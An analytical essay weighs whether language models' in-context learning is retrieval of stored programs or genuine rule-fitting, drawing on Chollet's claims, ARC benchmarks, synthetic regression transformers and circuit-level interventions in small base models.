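In an October 2023 essay on prompting, Chollet starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that gave each word a vector. These vectors turned out to support a kind of arithmetic, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In Chollet's view, a language model learns something similar on a far larger scale, storing millions of "vector programs", functions that turn one piece of text into another. Part of a prompt is the key that selects a program, and the rest is the program's input. If a prompt asks the model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the request to rewrite in a style is the key, and Shakespeare and the poem are inputs.

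On this account the store of programs is continuous, so a slightly different wording retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves almost the same way. Chollet takes this as evidence against understanding, because "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same task, and a system that understood the task wouldn't make users search for the better word. He also calls the database picture only a mental model, one of several worth keeping in mind.

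Chollet's later statements are mostly about tasks that a model hasn't met before. He tests models on such tasks with ARC, a set of puzzles that give a few input–output pairs and ask for the output of a new input. Each puzzle has its own rule, so ARC requires in-context learning of a new task each time. According to the technology news site The Decoder, his main evidence is that language models grew enormously up to GPT-4.5, yet that model scored only about 10% on ARC, while humans score above 95%. In the abstract of his workshop talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

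He makes an exception for systems that adapt while they work on a problem, which he dates to 2024. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say the main development of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one task. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Chollet on his weblog in January 2025 as saying that a system that passes the first version of ARC has "something that isn't pure memorized skill".

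Kambhampati's group made nearly the same distinction when it separated o1 from standard language models. But Chollet made a broader claim in 2026, telling Fast Company that current models struggle with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games without instructions, because they are "reliant on memorization and retrieval".

These claims differ in which systems they cover:

| Claim | Systems it covers | What the regression networks add |
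|---|---|---|
| A transformer can only average labels or tasks it has met | Every transformer | A counterexample |
| A language model approximately recalls its training text | Language models that answer without extended reasoning | No direct evidence, since the networks never saw text |
| A language model fetches stored programs and runs them | Language models | An example of a program that a network can store |
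| Models fail on unfamiliar tasks because they rely on memory | The models of early 2026 | Success on new tasks of a trained kind, and failures on other kinds |

### What one counterexample can refute

"Transformers can only look things up" is a claim about every possible setting of a transformer's weights, so a single network that does something else refutes it. Garg and colleagues' network is such a case. Its errors rule out both a single round of averaging over the prompt's labels and recall of any one stored task. Ordinary training produced this network, which makes it better evidence than weights a researcher chose by hand.

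The argument for the universal claim usually starts from the fact that attention returns weighted averages. Chollet uses a version of it to explain why language models interpolate. He argues that because each layer builds its vectors by mixing those of the layer before, a point midway between two vectors has an intermediate meaning. That may be true of a single layer, but it doesn't follow that the network's final output lies between data it has been given. As the two-head example showed, a layer can subtract one average from another and produce a value outside the range of the labels. Chollet himself doesn't draw that conclusion about the final output, since he says language models store arbitrarily complex functions.

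A claim about language models concerns only the weights that training on text produces. Garg and colleagues ask whether a model can be trained to learn a class of functions from examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes that line of work as studying the relation between inputs and outputs on synthetic tasks. Garg and colleagues' training prompts rewarded only regression, whereas passages that a model can continue only by fitting a new numerical rule are presumably a small part of ordinary text. Even when text contains columns of numbers, a model can often do well by applying general knowledge to the headings and familiar quantities.

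Some synthetic experiments also produce networks that behave as retrieval accounts describe, such as Raventós and colleagues' networks with small task pools and Bhattamishra and colleagues' nearest-neighbour copiers. A network trained on text could resemble any of the networks in these experiments. Which one it resembles presumably depends on how varied the tasks in text are and how often each recurs, but it is hard even to say what counts as one task in a web page.

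So the transformer's design neither proves nor refutes retrieval accounts of language models. The regression tests on pretrained models are more direct evidence, but they don't show that these models use the same method as the synthetic networks, and that method is itself unknown.

### Is a learned regression routine a retrieved program?

A defender of the program picture can accept all of this and say that training stored a regression routine in the network's weights, and that the network runs this routine on the examples. In a language model, the layout of the prompt would be the key that selects the routine from among millions.

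The claim that a model only retrieves stored programs is true of any system whose weights stay fixed while it works, and of the least-squares function in a spreadsheet, which a programmer stored and a user calls up by name. Nobody who believes in in-context learning denies it. The claim has consequences only if its defenders specify how many tasks one program covers. If each program handles a single regression weight vector, the model is looking up tasks, and experiments with different numbers of training tasks can test that. If one program handles every weight vector, the model has to determine the rule from the examples, and the two sides disagree only about the word "retrieval".

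We can put a number on how much the examples have to determine. Choosing one of $N$ equally likely tasks takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For a weight vector with $d$ independent Gaussian entries, reaching a normalised error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, by a standard result in information theory. Garg and colleagues' transformer has an error of 0.0006 with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, which gives about 107 bits. A store of 32 million weight vectors offers a choice worth only 25 bits, so the prompt must supply the other 82 in some way other than selecting an entry.

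| What the prompt has to settle | Possible tasks | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two made-up labels goes with which of two known classes | 2 | 1 |
| Which two bits out of 10 determine a parity | 45 | 5.5 |
| Which conjunction on 28 bits | about 23 trillion | 44 |
| A 20-dimensional weight vector, to an error of 0.0006 | continuous | 107 |

The bit count measures how much information has to come from the prompt, which isn't the same as how hard the task is. Transformers trained by Bhattamishra and colleagues learned conjunctions but failed on parity, even though parity needs far fewer bits.

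A model could also do something between retrieving whole programs and running a general routine. Nafar and colleagues describe a proposal by Li and colleagues (2024, not the group behind the nearest-neighbour proof) that models compose learned solutions as well as retrieving them whole, and they count both as retrieval. Choosing two programs to run in sequence, each from a store of a million, allows about 40 bits of choice, so composition greatly increases the number of solutions a store can provide. But a model that can combine stored solutions with any coefficients is doing regression again, as in the case of the 20 stored weight vectors.

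So the claim that language models only look things up can be tested if its defenders specify the size of the store and how its entries are combined. Otherwise, no result on new tasks could count against it, because they can always posit a more general program.

### Labels and kernels in ordinary classification

Most of the evidence about models trained on text comes from classification, and early results favoured the lookup view. According to Nafar and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2022) tested 12 language models and found that changing the labels in the examples made little or no difference to accuracy. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and what format to use. This is task lookup, because a model that ignores the labels can't be fitting a rule to them.

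Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the same classification tasks and argued that models do use the labels, though in what Nafar and colleagues call "an arbitrary manner". Li and colleagues replaced the inputs with alternative text and found that LLaMA 2 did no better than chance, even with 40 examples. Nafar and colleagues report that newer models learn well under similar conditions, so some of the disagreement comes from testing different models.

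Han and colleagues' kernel account is about how a model would use the labels. Their theorem assumes that the model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner who works out which of many hidden tasks in the training text produced the prompt. As the number of examples grows, the prediction approaches

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( v(x_{\text{query}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} v(x_i) \right) y_i$$

Here $v(x)$ lists what the text $x$ implies about the hidden state of the process that generates text, $\Sigma$ is the average of $v(x)v(x)^\top$, and $y_i$ is a vector that marks the label of example $i$. This is the same formula as Hsu and colleagues' regression with a stored covariance matrix, and its weights can be negative. Han and colleagues call the result kernel regression and also write it in the form of the smoothing formula, but they prove something closer to a linear fit on learned features.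 The proof also requires the true task to be among those that the model's training made possible. In this theorem, looking up the task and taking a weighted sum over the prompt are the same calculation.

Their experiments test something narrower. For each of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, they used the head's attention to each example as that example's weight in a vote over the labels. On six classification tasks, the best head's vote matched the model's answer between 63% and 86% of the time. Attention weights are positive, so this vote is prompt lookup. The similarity it relies on comes from training, because the heads tended to attend to examples for which the model, shown the text alone, would have made a similar prediction.

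The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers picked the best of 448 heads for each task, and with two possible labels even an unrelated vote would agree about half the time. GPT-J itself was right only 52% to 54% of the time on the three tasks about tweets, so it had little skill to explain. On a three-way task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-J was right 38% of the time, while kernel regression on the best head's features was right 97% of the time. With those scores, the two can agree on at most 41% of the questions. The model therefore can't have reached its answers through that kernel, although the kernel's accuracy shows that the information was present in that head's features.

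### A circuit that matches and copies

Han and colleagues compared a vote with the model's answers but didn't intervene on the model. Gao and Gao intervened on three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. (A base model has been trained on text only.) Their prompts list up to twelve sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, and end with an unlabelled sentence. Training can't have taught the models what "foo" means here, so they have to get it from the prompt.

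At each label in the prompt, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers record the class of the sentence before it, so the label's position holds both the label and its class. When the model reaches the unlabelled sentence, it works out that sentence's class. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare this class with the recorded ones and copy the labels whose classes match. About two dozen other heads suppress whichever label came last, which cancels a bias towards recent examples.

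To test the first step, the researchers replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class and left its label alone. They measured the change in the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. In Qwen3-4B the margin fell by 2.87, which means the odds of the right label fell by a factor of about 18. Copying only the recorded classes from the altered prompt into the original, across nine layers, reproduced 2.35 of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by 0.08. The lookup therefore depends almost entirely on a sentence's class.

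Each copying head divides its attention roughly according to

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + C}$$

where $m$ is the share that goes to matching labels, $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt, $n$ is how many of them match, and $L$ is the head's preference for a match. $C$ covers everything else, mainly the first position in the prompt, where these heads put attention they don't spend on labels. With six matches out of twelve, $L = 2$ and $C = 6$, the share is 0.79. Apart from the extra term $C$, this is kernel smoothing with a similarity score that takes only two values, $e^L$ for the same class and 1 for the other.

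The formula fitted most heads well on prompts with twelve examples and also predicted their behaviour on prompts with one example per class, but it failed on prompts with eighteen examples. There, more than nine in ten heads attended less to the matching labels than it predicted, apparently because each head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among them. The heads that push against the last label subtract instead of averaging, so the whole circuit isn't strictly a smoother, although it can only give answers that are already in the prompt.

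Gao and Gao conclude that in this setting "in-context learning is retrieval", with no step that resembles fitting a rule. The evidence for the lookup is good because it comes from interventions with matched controls, repeated in three models. But the setting leaves little room for other methods. A made-up label has no meaning outside the prompt, so the model can only produce it by copying, and once the model knows the two classes, the examples need to supply just one bit: which label goes with which class. Lookup is the best method here, as it is in Bhattamishra and colleagues' nearest-neighbour task. Gao and Gao didn't study numerical prompts, where the right answer may not be among the labels, and they say their account covers a narrow setting.

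The lookup also depends on computation beyond lookup in the prompt. To find the matching labels, the model must first use features learned from text to work out whether a sentence is a complaint. When the classes depended on something the model doesn't represent in an easily readable form, such as parity or the third letter of a word, the examples didn't help, however many there were. Writing the missing class into the model's activations by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Gao and Gao call the link between readable classes and successful learning correlational. If it holds generally, in-context learning in these models is limited to attaching new labels to classes they already have.

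The same researchers also trained a small transformer from scratch on a synthetic version of the task, which directly tests how far synthetic results transfer. The small network learned to look up labels as the language models do, but it lacked a signal that lets their copying heads read the labels only if some label has already appeared twice. This signal never appeared in six training runs on two kinds of data. Gao and Gao reasoned that looking up a label had always helped in those data, whereas most ordinary text contains nothing to look up. When they changed the training prompts so that labels that never repeated gave no useful information, four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed the signal. So even on the same task, a synthetic network can share a language model's main mechanism but differ in when it uses it.

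### What a corpus-retrieval claim has to predict

None of this tests corpus retrieval directly. "Approximate" recall can explain any error, and "interpolation" can explain any answer that appears in no document, so testing the retrieval claim requires a prediction that a rival account doesn't share. One such prediction is that when the examples in a prompt contradict what the training text implies, the model's answer will follow the training text.

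Gao and Gao did this test with meaningful labels. They ran each prompt twice, once with the natural labels, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food, and once with the labels swapped. A model that only recalled what the words mean would give the natural answer both times, so its margin for the answer that the examples imply would be positive on the first prompt and equally negative on the second. A model that used only the examples would have the same margin on both. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference measures the effect of the words' meanings.

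| Qwen3 base model | Margin, natural labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Pull of the examples | Pull of the meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Neither pure account fits any of the four models. Word meanings and the examples have about equal influence in the smallest model, and the examples' relative influence grows with model size. Recall of training text explains at most the influence of word meanings, and probably less, because knowing what "animal" means is different from remembering a passage about animals.

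The same numbers may explain why Min and colleagues found that labels hardly mattered. With random labels, the pull of the examples roughly cancels out and the pull of the meanings remains. In the 4-billion-parameter model, that remaining pull is about 2.5, or odds of 12 to 1 for the right word. Accuracy would barely fall, even though the same model uses the labels whenever they agree with each other. An experiment with random labels therefore can't show that a model is unable to learn from labels. Nafar and colleagues' regression prompts avoid this problem because a number on its own has no meaning to fall back on, and random labels seriously hurt performance there.

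If language models retrieve answers from their corpus, their accuracy should also fall as problems of equal difficulty get further from anything in the training text. Garg and colleagues could calculate this effect for their network because they knew how many weight vectors it had been trained on and how far a new one would be from the nearest. Researchers have to guess at it for language models. Nafar and colleagues found that, without examples, the models mostly did no better on Indian admissions data than a method that always predicts the average. They attributed this to the data's scarcity in the training text, but the data may also be harder to predict from general knowledge. Rezaee cites work by Bordt and colleagues in which some strong results on tables with few examples couldn't be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmark. Ma and colleagues used a better control, datasets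 from after the training cutoffs, and found no sign that the models depended on recall.

Sensitivity to wording is a weaker test of retrieval than Chollet suggests. If a model retrieves answers by key, a rewording with the same meaning can change its answer, but the same can happen with any imperfect calculation. Hill and colleagues' regression networks weren't fetching stored tasks, yet rotating a prompt made them fail.

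Chollet made the clearest prediction, about unfamiliar games, and later results have largely gone against it. When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in 2026, every leading model scored below 1% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had custom software for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard conditions (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

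The score measures efficiency. For each level, it is the number of actions a good first-time human player needs divided by the number the model needs, then squared and capped at 1. A model that scored 62.7% on every level would use about 26% more actions than the human. A system that was lost in unseen games seems unlikely to do that well.

The result is weaker evidence about what a language model does in a single pass, the subject of the regression experiments. The standard conditions let a model keep notes as it plays, so Astra can adapt during a game, and Chollet and Kambhampati had both distinguished adaptive or reasoning systems from ordinary language models. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but points out that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is or how the system works.

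Even if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, that would not mean Astra plays by recalling them, just as training a network on many regression tasks does not mean it merely stores those tasks. The equivalent of Hill and colleagues' unfamiliar directions would be games unlike any that Astra had trained on.
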